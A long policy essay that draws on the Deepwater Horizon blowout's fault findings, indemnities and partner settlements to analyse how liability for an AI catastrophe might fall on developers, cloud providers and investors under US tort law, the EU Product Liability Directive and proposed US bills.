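Several people could have stopped the work. Vidrine could have ordered a new test at any time. Hafle could have checked the well's data on his office computer and told the rig to stop. Transocean's crew had stop-work authority and could close the blowout preventer without BP's permission. The Halliburton staff monitoring the data had to report anything unusual but could not shut the well themselves. Anadarko and MOEX had no role in running the test.

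The crew had the right to stop work but still habitually deferred to BP. Randy Ezell, a senior Transocean supervisor who was off duty at the time of the blowout, testified that the crew could have stopped if something looked wrong, but that "it was BP's well" and BP had the final say on the test.

The people on the rig had also talked each other into the same mistake. They attributed the pressure to a "bladder effect", which no witness at the trial had ever heard of as a reason to pass such a test. Five days after the blowout, the other well site leader, Bob Kaluza, explained the theory in an email, and a BP vice president replied with more than 500 question marks. Giving several people the power to stop work helps much less when they adopt one another's explanation.

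A knowledgeable BP engineer was visiting the rig that day, but nobody asked him about the readings. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama set up, said in a statement quoted by Energy Voice that "the blowout might never have happened" if anyone had consulted him or an engineer on shore.

Barbier's findings make that less certain, because Vidrine did speak to an engineer on shore, Hafle, with 36 minutes still left to shut the well. There is no evidence that he told Transocean's crew what Hafle had said, so the people at the controls apparently never heard the best reason to shut it. BP's investigators knew about the call but left it out of their report, and Barbier inferred that they wanted to spare BP further blame. AI partners would therefore need both a right to see test results and a rule that whoever learns of a contradictory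 result must stop the work until someone has explained it.

The Macondo test was also unusually easy to interpret. Every expert agreed that it was pass or fail, and that an unclear result counted as a fail. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models are rarely so simple, so it is easier to accept a reassuring theory about their results.

### Late and over budget

According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, by 9 April BP was $60 million over budget and 54 days behind schedule, and each further day cost it about $1 million. The rig was due at another well and then at a prospect called Kaskida, where BP had to start drilling by 16 May or risk losing the lease.

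The commission concluded that the root cause of the blowout was a failure of management by BP, Halliburton and Transocean (Moritis, 2011, *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout*). It also found that many of the decisions that raised the risk of a blowout had saved the companies time and money, intentionally or not.

Barbier found that profit drove three of BP's decisions. BP drilled the last 100 feet with little or no safety margin, skipped a test of the cement, and pumped leftover material into the well, partly to avoid paying to dispose of it. That material probably blocked the kill line and caused the false reading of zero.

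Barbier did not treat every cost-saving choice as reckless. Some parties argued that BP had picked an unsafe design for the well's inner pipe to save money, but he found that its engineers had debated the options thoroughly and that cost was only one of several considerations.

A vote by the partners probably would not have slowed BP down. Anadarko and MOEX were paying their shares of the well's cost, so they also stood to gain from finishing quickly.

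### BP's bill to its partners

After the blowout, BP billed Anadarko and MOEX for their shares of the cleanup and damage claims, but both refused to pay. In June 2010 Anadarko's chief executive, Jim Hackett, blamed the disaster on reckless decisions by BP. Under the operating agreement, such recklessness would have left BP to bear the loss alone. Anadarko sued in April 2011, alleging gross negligence, and by October BP had invoiced it for $6.1 billion, according to Claims Journal's *BP Gets $4 Billion from Anadarko for Oil Spill Costs* (2011).

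MOEX settled first, in May 2011, for $1.065 billion. In October, Anadarko agreed to pay $4 billion and hand over its 25 percent interest in the block, as Offshore's *Anadarko, BP settle Macondo damage claims* (2011) reported. In return, BP dropped its invoices, gave up any claim to future costs, and promised to cover Anadarko against most claims for damage from the spill. BP announced that the deal also ended the companies' proceedings under the joint operating agreement, and Anadarko withdrew its allegation of gross negligence.

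The price suggests that neither company was sure of winning. Anadarko paid about two-thirds of what BP had billed it, although it would have owed far less if it had proved BP's gross negligence. But the bills were still growing. If the shared costs had reached $40 billion, Anadarko's 25 percent share would have been $10 billion, so the $4 billion settlement protected it from a much larger bill. MOEX paid about $107 million for each percentage point it owned and Anadarko $160 million, although their deals differed.

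The best-known dispute over an operator's gross negligence therefore ended without a ruling on the clause. Barbier found BP grossly negligent almost three years later, which suggests Anadarko had a strong case. Anadarko might still have lost, because Barbier applied a federal pollution law, while arbitrators would have had to apply the terms of the operating agreement. The arbitration might also have been private. A lawyer quoted by Out-Law News noted that arbitration is normal, and confidential, in international energy contracts.

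### What BP owed its contractors

BP also had to resolve with Transocean and Halliburton who owed what. Under the 1998 rig contract, Transocean was responsible for pollution from its own equipment at or above the surface of the sea, and BP was responsible for pollution from below the surface, even if Transocean's negligence had caused it. BP argued that it could not be required to pay for Transocean's gross negligence.

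Barbier held in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order and Reasons* (January 2012) that the indemnity would still apply in a case of gross negligence, but only to some kinds of payment. Five days later he applied the same reasoning to Halliburton.

| What the contractor might owe or want to escape | Does the contract protect a grossly negligent contractor? |
|---|---|
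| Compensation to outsiders for oil from the well | Yes, BP must cover it |
| Punitive damages | No |
| Civil penalties under the Clean Water Act | No, and not for ordinary negligence either |
| BP's claims for its own losses | No |

The last row concerns a release, in which one party to a contract gives up its right to sue the other. If a release could cover gross negligence, BP would have had no remedy for its loss. An indemnity only changes who pays the victims, so they can still recover compensation. Barbier also noted that the contract left Transocean responsible for its crew's deaths and injuries and for the loss of the rig, which gave it a reason to be careful. He saw no sign that one side had bullied the other. BP, which wanted to get out of the bargain, was the larger company, worth $133 billion in 2011 compared with Transocean's $16 billion.

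Penalties were different because they are meant to punish and deter. A court sets a Clean Water Act penalty partly according to how blameworthy and rich the polluter is, which makes little sense if someone else pays it. Fraud might also have voided the indemnity. BP accused Halliburton of hiding cement test results. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order and Reasons* (2012) on Halliburton's contract, Barbier agreed that fraud could void an indemnity but left the question for later.

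An AI developer and a cloud provider could use this distinction. The California summer camp ruling concerned a release, so it does not necessarily bar a promise to pay other people's claims. But Barbier applied maritime law, and a state court might weigh the two policies differently.

### Fault and payment

In September 2014 Barbier found BP reckless and Transocean and Halliburton negligent. He put 67 percent of the fault on BP, 30 percent on Transocean and 3 percent on Halliburton. He found that Vidrine and Hafle's failure to order a new test was by itself gross negligence, and that a series of smaller failings, taken together, was too. The second finding differs from the Texas court's approach in *IP Petroleum*. BP said it strongly disagreed and would appeal, according to Courthouse News, but it settled with the government the following year.

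The contractors' indemnities and releases stood because neither contractor had been grossly negligent, so these percentages did not decide who finally paid. If outsiders had won $10 billion for damage from the well's oil, Transocean's share by fault would have been $3 billion and Halliburton's $300 million, but BP would have paid both amounts under the indemnities. Transocean itself paid $1 billion in civil penalties, which it could not pass on.

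Barbier also had to decide whose conduct counted as BP's. He held that under the Clean Water Act, a company is responsible for its employees' conduct whatever their rank. For punitive damages, binding precedent required the misconduct to come from company policy or a policy-making official. Vidrine and Hafle were neither senior enough nor carrying out a policy, so BP avoided punitive damages that the judge thought its conduct deserved. He noted that the rank of the person who misreads a pressure test presumably makes no difference to how the oil behaves.

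If the operating agreement had counted only the most senior manager's conduct, BP could probably have kept its protection from its partners for the same reason.

### What the owners owed outsiders

Two federal laws applied to the well's owners regardless of their contracts. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 requires "responsible parties" to pay for cleanup and damage without proof of fault. For an offshore well, these are the companies that hold the lease. Barbier ruled in 2012 that BP and Anadarko were responsible parties for the oil from the well and that Transocean was not, according to Environmental Law Reporter. BP and Anadarko were jointly and severally liable, Insurance Journal (2012) reported.

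Under the act, the owners of an offshore well in 2010 had to pay all cleanup costs, but their liability for other damage, such as lost fishing income, was capped at $75 million. The cap does not apply if the spill was caused by gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety rule by an owner or its agents or contractors. BP waived the cap. Anadarko did not, and in 2014 Barbier reversed part of an earlier ruling and decided that the failure of BP's cement could remove Anadarko's cap. A passive owner could therefore lose its cap because of someone else's mistake. By then the cap mattered less to Anadarko, because BP had promised to cover such claims.

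That promise could not end Anadarko's liability to the victims. The act lets companies agree on who will finally bear the cost, but each remains liable to outsiders. If BP had gone bankrupt, victims could still have claimed from Anadarko, and BP's indemnity would have been worth little.

The Clean Water Act adds a penalty for each barrel spilled. An owner can owe up to $1,100 a barrel even without fault, and a grossly negligent polluter can owe almost four times as much. Davis Wright Tremaine's *BP Has Settled Its Clean Water Act Penalty Claims* (2015) describes naming non-operators in oil spill cases as almost unprecedented before Macondo. Anadarko fought the claim against it as far as the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case in June 2015.

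Barbier had estimated the spill at 3.19 million barrels, so Anadarko faced a penalty of up to $3.5 billion. The government asked for well over $1 billion, according to AP's *Gulf Oil Spill*. In November 2015 Barbier set the penalty at $159.5 million, or $50 a barrel. He balanced the seriousness of the spill against Anadarko's lack of blame, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Passive Owner Fined Nearly $160MM for DWH Spill* (2015). MOEX had already settled its pollution case for $90 million, including $45 million in federal penalties and $25 million for the five Gulf states.

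Anadarko objected that penalising a non-operator for events beyond its control was inconsistent with the act's purpose, according to Offshore Engineer's *Anadarko hit with US$159.5 million Macondo fine*. It had a point, since an owner that cannot stop the work cannot prevent the spill. But Anadarko had chosen to invest in a well that BP ran, and Barbier considered its stake enough to make it part of the "polluting enterprise", as quoted in Stempel (2015), *Anadarko Ordered To Pay $159.5 Million Fine for 2010 Gulf Spill*. A penalty for owners gives investors a reason to check an operator's safety record before buying a share. This one was probably too small to change many decisions, since it was 4 percent of what Anadarko had already paid BP.

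### BP could pay

BP had budgeted $55 billion for the spill by late 2015, according to Energy Voice. In July 2016 it put its total charges at $61.6 billion before tax, and further claims raised them above $65 billion by early 2018. The partners' $5.07 billion was less than a tenth of that, although together they had owned 35 percent of the well. Some of the difference comes from costs that BP could never have shared, such as its criminal fines and its own $5.5 billion Clean Water Act penalty.

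| Company | Role | Share of fault | Main payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | Operator, 65% owner | 67% | More than $65 billion in total |
| Anadarko | 25% owner | None | $4 billion to BP and a $159.5 million penalty |
| MOEX | 10% owner | Not assessed | $1.065 billion to BP and a $90 million pollution settlement |
| Transocean | Owned and crewed the rig | 30% | $1 billion in civil penalties, among other payments |
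| Halliburton | Cement and data monitoring | 3% | $1.1 billion settlement with civil claimants |

BP raised the money by suspending its dividend and selling tens of billions of dollars of assets. Under pressure from the White House, it also set up a $20 billion trust for claims within two months of the explosion. The courts might not have made the group pay that much so quickly. A subsidiary held the lease, and Barbier later found that the parent company, BP p.l.c., was not liable under maritime law.

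Almost every promise to pay in the Macondo contracts depended on BP. It indemnified Transocean and Halliburton for oil from the well, and after the settlement it indemnified Anadarko too. If BP had been worth $10 billion, those indemnities would have failed together, when the contractors and other owners needed them. One accident with a very rich operator is weak evidence of how the same clauses would work if the operator could not pay.

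An AI developer might or might not be able to pay for a loss the size of the Macondo spill. Anthropic raised enough money in 2026 to cover one on paper, but it has promised to spend far more than that on computing. A smaller developer with an equally dangerous model could not pay nearly that much. The damage from Macondo was also limited by how much oil escaped before BP capped the well, while an engineered virus could spread to every country and cost trillions of dollars, more than any company could pay.

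Proving what happened could also be harder. Barbier could follow the pressure readings minute by minute because Halliburton had sent its data to shore as the crew worked. Transocean's data sank with the rig. After an AI catastrophe, the evidence might be spread across several clouds, and some might never have been stored.

The largest gap between oil and AI is in the law. Victims of the spill did not have to show that Anadarko had done anything wrong, because Congress had made leaseholders responsible for spills 20 years earlier. Amazon and Google hold shares in Anthropic and run its models, but they hold no equivalent of an oil lease that would make them responsible in the same way.

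## Whom victims can sue

A contract between AI partners can set how they split damages, but it can't stop an injured outsider from suing any of them. After an oil spill, American law makes even passive leaseholders pay without proof of fault. No comparable statute covers AI, so in the United States the victims of a catastrophe would mostly depend on ordinary tort law. Their strongest case would be against the developer. A claim against a cloud provider would be weaker unless the provider also sold or ran the model, and a claim against an investor would usually be weaker still.

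### The developer

The most obvious claim is negligence. Victims must prove that the developer owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused a kind of harm the law compensates. Judges have hardly begun to decide how much care a frontier developer owes to strangers. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share the responsibility.

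In the RAND primer *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) expect existing negligence law to apply to AI developers. They warn that a developer greatly increases its exposure to liability if its testing and safeguards fall short of the industry's best. Matching common industry practice may not be enough to avoid liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

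Under strict product liability, both customers and bystanders can sue without proving that the developer was careless. But they must show that the product was defective, often by pointing to a safer design the developer could have used, such as a better filter. They must also persuade the court that an AI model is a product, since courts have often treated software as a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a chatbot for her teenage son's suicide. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the court let her claim against the developer proceed because it concerned defects in the app's design, not the ideas the chatbot expressed.

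Causation may be the hardest part of a victim's claim to prove. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos told a Senate hearing in September 2026 how an AI model had guided an attacker into a water utility's control network. The attack involved more than 2,800 attempts to use login credentials. If such an attack poisoned a town's water, the developer could reply that the attacker would have got in anyway or used another company's model.

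Suppose experts agree that an attacker of this skill would succeed 40 percent of the time without the model and 60 percent of the time with it. Of every 60 successful attacks with the model, 40 would have succeeded anyway, so there is a one-in-three chance that the model made the difference in any given one. American civil courts normally require more than an even chance. On these figures alone, the victims could win only if the model more than doubled the attacker's chance of success.

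The developer could also blame the criminal. Courts sometimes treat a deliberate crime as breaking the link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm, but not if the crime was a foreseeable result of that carelessness. A developer whose published safety framework lists cyberattacks among the main dangers of its models would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

Even victims who prove causation may recover nothing if they have lost only money. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak at a gas storage field drove thousands of households out of a Los Angeles suburb, and local businesses lost their customers. California's Supreme Court rejected the businesses' negligence claims because the leak had not injured the plaintiffs or damaged their property. By the same reasoning, the family of a hospital patient who died because of a cyberattack could sue, but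 a shop that lost a week's sales probably couldn't. The Oil Pollution Act, by contrast, lets people claim lost income.

### The cloud provider

A company that only rents out machines resembles a supplier of parts. American product law generally makes such a supplier liable if the part is defective, or if the supplier plays a substantial role in building it into the finished product and the combination is dangerous. A server that works properly doesn't become defective because a customer trains a dangerous model on it. SpaceX, which rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic, would therefore have a strong defence. Amazon's position is less simple because Anthropic also calls it a training partner, though helping to speed up training is different from designing the model's safeguards.

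The mother in *Garcia* also sued Google, Character's larger partner. Character's founders had worked on chatbots at Google, which supplied Character with cloud computing. The judge let the mother argue that Google had provided a component of the defective product and had knowingly helped Character do wrong. The families suing the two companies agreed to settle in early 2026, so no jury decided how much responsibility Google bore.

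Cloud providers that sell models are easier to sue, because product liability reaches sellers as well as manufacturers. State courts have disagreed over whether this makes Amazon liable for goods that outside merchants sell on its site. In *Bolger v. Amazon.com* (2020), a laptop battery exploded and burned the buyer. A California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable because it had stored the battery, taken the payment and delivered the package. In *Amazon.com v. McMillan* (2021), a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control. The Texas Supreme Court held that Amazon was not a "seller" under Texas law because it had never owned the remote.

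AWS does more for Claude on Bedrock than Amazon did for the exploding battery in *Bolger*, because it also runs the model. A California court that followed *Bolger* might treat AWS as part of the chain of distribution, if the court accepted that access to a model is a product. In Texas, AWS could argue that it isn't liable because it never owned Claude.

Monitoring creates a separate risk of liability. Under a widely accepted rule of negligence, a company that takes on a safety task for someone else can owe reasonable care to the strangers whom the task protects. Anthropic relies on AWS to review Claude traffic on Bedrock. If AWS staff ignored clear signs that a Bedrock customer was preparing an attack, the victims could argue that AWS had failed to take reasonable care in a task it had accepted. This argument would be weaker if AWS had never agreed to review the traffic, though a court might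 then ask why nobody was monitoring it.

### The investor

Shareholders normally risk only the money they put in. If Anthropic owed $50 billion and couldn't pay, Amazon could lose the value of its shares but would not have to cover the shortfall. A court can set this protection aside if an owner has failed to treat the company as separate from itself, for example by mixing the company's money with its own or leaving the company with far too little capital for its business. That exception would rarely apply to an investor such as Amazon, which holds a minority stake in a company that has its own directors and more than $100 billion in cash.

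An investor can also be liable for its own actions. The leading American case, *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), concerned a polluted chemical plant in Michigan. Federal law made the company that operated the plant pay for the cleanup, and the government sought the costs from its parent company, CPC International. The Supreme Court held that CPC was not liable merely because it owned the subsidiary, monitored its performance and supervised its budget, as parent companies normally do. But CPC would be directly liable if it had itself managed operations "specifically related to pollution". A CPC employee who held no position at the subsidiary had played a conspicuous part in dealing with the plant's toxic risks, so the court sent the case back for a closer look at that employee's work.

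*Bestfoods* interpreted a pollution statute, so it would be only an analogy in an AI case, but state courts have applied similar ideas to ordinary accidents. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007), the families of two workers killed in an oil refinery fire argued that the parent company's cost-cutting had made the refinery unsafe. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a parent could be liable if it imposed a budget through specific instructions, disregarded the subsidiary's interests and could foresee the injury.

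Both courts considered who controlled the dangerous activity. By that standard, Amazon and Google seem safe from liability as holders of non-voting shares in Anthropic. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation seems less safe, because its safety committee can halt OpenAI's releases. That committee deals directly with the danger, much like the CPC employee in Michigan. Microsoft's staff may have been in a similar position when they sat on the joint Deployment Safety Board.

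Victims might also argue that two companies had formed a joint venture, which would make each liable for the other's mistakes. Courts usually look for a common purpose, joint control and an agreement to share profits and losses. Microsoft and OpenAI have shared revenue, and once shared a safety board, but sharing revenue is not the same as sharing losses. A clause denying any joint venture would help the companies but would not be decisive. The Texas owners in *State v. Harrington*, whose operator drilled under a neighbour's land, had not meant to form a partnership either.

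The third way to hold an investor liable is to show that it helped someone else do wrong. In *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk argued that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose and that Microsoft had aided and abetted them with its money and its push for commercial products. The trial judge found enough evidence about Microsoft's knowledge to let a jury hear the claim. In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). A claim for aiding a wrong requires proof of the wrong itself, so Musk could recover nothing from Microsoft.

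*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) is a better guide to a catastrophe than the verdict, because Musk's claim concerned a charity's purpose, not injuries, and jury verdicts do not bind other courts. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the group use their platforms. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the companies had not knowingly and substantially helped with that attack. Knowing that some customers were dangerous was not enough. An investor or cloud provider that had heard only general warnings about AI could make the same argument. The argument would be weaker for one that had seen a failed safety test and then supplied the computers for the launch.

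### How a safety veto can backfire

A partner that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to know little and control nothing. A right to see test results can give it the knowledge that makes it vulnerable to an aiding and abetting claim. A right to block a release brings it closer to the kind of control that mattered in *Bestfoods*. If it agrees to check the developer's safeguards, it can also be liable for checking them badly. Non-operators in oil ventures face a similar choice, as Anadarko's case showed.

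Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 billion catastrophe. A cloud provider without a veto thinks there is a 2 percent chance a court would make it pay for the loss, so its expected bill is $2 million. With a veto, it could halve the chance of a catastrophe, but its chance of having to pay if one happened would rise to 10 percent, bringing its expected bill to $5 million. The veto would save the public $50 million on average, but the provider's expected bill would be $3 million higher.

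In *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990), a federal appeals court suggested that a bank could owe cleanup costs under American pollution law if it was involved enough in a borrower's finances to influence how the borrower handled hazardous waste. This gave banks a reason to keep away from their borrowers' environmental problems, so Congress changed the law in 1996. A lender may now inspect a site, monitor the borrower and require it to clean up without becoming liable as an operator. The lender loses this protection if it takes over decisions about environmental compliance, but not if it has the power to control the borrower and doesn't use it.

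A similar rule for AI could protect a cloud provider or investor that in good faith reviews a developer's tests, delays a release or suspends a model. But a partner could use its veto badly, for example by approving every release without reading the evidence, so the protection should depend on a real review by qualified staff, with a written record. It should not cover a partner that hides a danger it has found. The partner would still be liable for its own work, such as monitoring customers on its servers.

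Partners could protect themselves more easily by contract, but the protection would be weaker. The developer could indemnify a partner for claims arising from the partner's safety review, but the indemnity would be worth little if the catastrophe bankrupted the developer. The partners could also give the veto to the independent panel that would rule on delayed releases. The panel's members would then need insurance, because they would face the same lawsuits with less money to pay damages.

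Congress could instead hold companies liable whether or not they control a model, as it did for the owners of offshore wells. If every company with a large financial interest in a model had to help pay after a disaster, acquiring a veto would no longer increase what it owed. But this would also make lenders and shareholders liable even if they could not realistically prevent the harm. Many might then refuse to invest, and Congress would have to distinguish Amazon from a pension fund that owns a few Anthropic shares.

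### Europe's new product rules

Victims in the European Union will soon have clearer rights under its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product whether customers download it or use it over the internet. People can claim against the manufacturer for death or injury, damage to private property, or loss of personal data without proving negligence, but they still have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

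The directive makes those two things easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the missing element once the victim shows that it is likely. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes a victim even if a third party, such as a hacker, helped cause the damage. That rule applies only if the product was defective, and a model is not necessarily defective just because a determined criminal found a way to misuse it.

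Several companies can count as manufacturers. Microsoft, for example, sells Copilot assistants under its own name and builds some of them on OpenAI's models. If a defect in one of those models made Copilot unsafe, a victim could claim from Microsoft as the maker of the product and from OpenAI as the maker of a component. The two would be jointly and severally liable, and neither could limit its liability to the victim by contract. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control also becomes a manufacturer. A company that only provides cloud computing is harder to classify, because the directive covers some digital services that a product needs to work but was not written mainly for rented computing.

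The directive has large gaps in its coverage of a catastrophe. It compensates only individuals, so a company would have to sue under other laws if a cyberattack closed its factories. Manufacturers can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which might excuse some of the strangest AI failures. The new rules also apply only to products that reach the market after the deadline. A model already on sale by then would normally fall under the 1985 directive, unless an update changed it enough to make it a new product.

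The EU's AI Act aims to prevent harm but gives victims no new right to damages. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine companies that break these rules. A company that modifies someone else's model can take on a provider's duties for its changes. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines say this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original model. A breach of the act might still help victims under the Product Liability Directive, since a court must presume a defect if a product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. The Commission also proposed a directive on negligence claims involving AI but dropped it in 2025.

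### California and New York

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, gives injured people a new claim. Both laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. State officials enforce them through civil penalties, which SB 53 caps at $1 million per violation. SB 53 does let employees sue over retaliation for reporting a danger.

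Victims could still use the documents these laws require as evidence of negligence, especially if a developer had broken its own promises. A developer that had kept its promises would cite the same documents in its defence. Some other states may go further. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes proposals to make developers and deployers jointly liable, and others to protect companies that follow recognised risk-management practices.

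### The proposals in Congress

The White House mostly wants to keep existing law. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Bessent and David Sacks argue that liability works better than new rules. They may be right that a company fears a large verdict more than a fine of $1 million, but the threat depends on courts being willing to impose such a verdict. Stanciuc also reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, sees a gap in existing law because an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and nobody would be held responsible. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to apply to software acting on its own.

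Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close that gap with the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to 葉, it would amend the hacking law to create two kinds of criminal and civil liability. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to install reasonable safeguards. Someone who deployed an agent knowing that it would recklessly cause damage would also be liable. A cloud provider that sells a model could presumably count as a developer or a deployer, depending on how the bill defines them.

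Hawley compared AI to other products and told the hearing that a company should be responsible if it recklessly makes an agent that shuts down a hospital's emergency room. His Republican colleagues were less enthusiastic. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to stay ahead of China. Their concern about cost was fair, but a recklessness test should worry only a developer that ignores a serious danger. The looser "should have known" test would affect more companies, since every leading model can now find security flaws.

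Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, went further in October with a draft called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. It would make developers liable for harm their agents cause even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, also urged Congress at the Hawley hearing to adopt strict liability for developers, although he thinks state tort law is flexible enough to handle part of the problem.

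Under the draft, victims would not have to argue over which precautions were reasonable, an argument they could lose simply because the developer knows far more about its model. A developer could fairly object that it doesn't control what a customer tells an agent to do. If a customer ordered an agent to break into a competitor's network, it would be odd for the developer to pay all the damages and the customer none. The strength of this objection would depend largely on whether the final bill let the developer recover money from such a customer.

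The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, deals more directly with how to divide liability. It would treat AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers. A deployer could be liable for misusing or modifying a system, but could ask a court to dismiss the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The contents list of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* also has a part on "unconscionable liability limitations", aimed at the kind of contract terms AI companies use to cap what they owe.

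Anthropic has been lobbying for its own bill. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which summarises a Politico report, describes a draft that would let the government block a release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. An independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would examine the developer and its models. The developer could pay the evaluator if the payment did not affect the evaluator's independence. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had promoted since June.

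These thresholds concern when the government may stop a model, so they would not take away the right of a smaller accident's victim to sue. High thresholds would let developers release most models without proving them harmless, but they would also leave the government unable to stop a model likely to cause many smaller accidents. Tom's Hardware points out that the draft would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to block a model.

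Other drafts combine a duty of care with limits on state law. In September, Senate negotiators were working on one that would also let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A March draft, the Trump America AI Act, would require both developers and deployers to guard against foreseeable harm. It would override certain state AI rules but let states offer greater protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

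| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | New claim for victims |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | National laws due by 9 December | Yes, without proof of negligence |
| EU AI Act | Duties on general-purpose models already apply | No |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill from 2025, not passed | Yes, against developers and some deployers |
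| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced on 1 October, not passed | Yes, over hacking |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft of 7 October | Yes, against developers, even careful ones |
| Anthropic's draft | Politico reported it in October | None reported |

None of the American bills was close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in September that none of the 11 had reached a vote of the full House. But Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and plan to work on testing, consumer protection and liability from January, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). They had not yet chosen a bill, and President Trump could veto any they passed.

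### Should developers pay for risks nobody can insure?

A developer can't lose more than it has, so ordinary damages give it little reason to care whether a disaster would cost $100 billion or $10 trillion. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay for that danger after smaller accidents. Developers of advanced systems would be strictly liable, and juries could add punitive damages when an accident shows that the developer had also risked something far worse.

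Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million, but the developer could never pay $1 trillion if it happened. To make the developer bear that expected cost in advance, a court would have to add $10 billion of punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened, since a 1 in 100 chance of paying $10 billion has an expected cost of $100 million. The developer would then gain from any precaution that removed both risks for less than $101 million, its total expected liability.

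A 1 in 10,000 chance is hard to estimate. A jury would hear experts whose figures differed by a factor of a hundred, and the damages would differ by as much. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would satisfy the Constitution, and the award in this example would be 100 times the ordinary damages. Weil's proposal would probably need legislation, and even then the courts might resist. It also depends on a smaller accident happening first and on the developer still having the money to pay when it does.

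Strict liability on its own has more support in existing law. Courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, where a serious risk remains even if everyone takes care. A court could also apply it to training frontier models, since only a handful of companies do it. Applying it to chatbot use would be harder, because the rule usually excludes common activities and more than a billion people use AI.

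The RAND primer takes a less radical position, showing how far ordinary negligence law might go without new doctrines from the courts. Negligence would reward a developer that tests carefully, whereas strict liability would make the same developer pay for an accident that nobody knew how to prevent. But negligence works best when a court can say what a careful company would have done, so victims of a frontier model might lose because the danger was new. In an early statement to senators, the Institute for Law & AI agreed that existing law would work well in some respects, but expected it to deter criminal misuse too little and sometimes to penalise the wrong companies.

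### One defendant or several

International nuclear law makes the operator of a power plant pay for an accident, even if a supplier's faulty part caused it, a rule lawyers call channelling. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) recommends a similar rule for frontier AI, under which developers would have strict, exclusive but limited liability for catastrophic events and would have to insure against them.

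Channelling liability to the developer would spare victims years of litigation over which company caused what, and an insurer would have to examine one company instead of five. It would also fix the problem with safety vetoes, because if victims could sue only Anthropic, Google could inspect Anthropic's tests and block a dangerous release without fear of being sued for doing so. The developer also decides how to train the model and usually knows the most about it.

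However, exclusive liability would suit a nuclear plant better than a model that AWS runs out of its developer's sight. If victims could never sue AWS, it would have less reason to pay for good monitoring on Bedrock. Exclusive liability could also leave victims with large uncompensated losses. If an attack caused $10 billion of damage and the developer and its insurers could raise only $4 billion, victims would get 40 cents for each dollar they lost. If AWS were jointly and severally liable, they could collect the remaining $6 billion from it.

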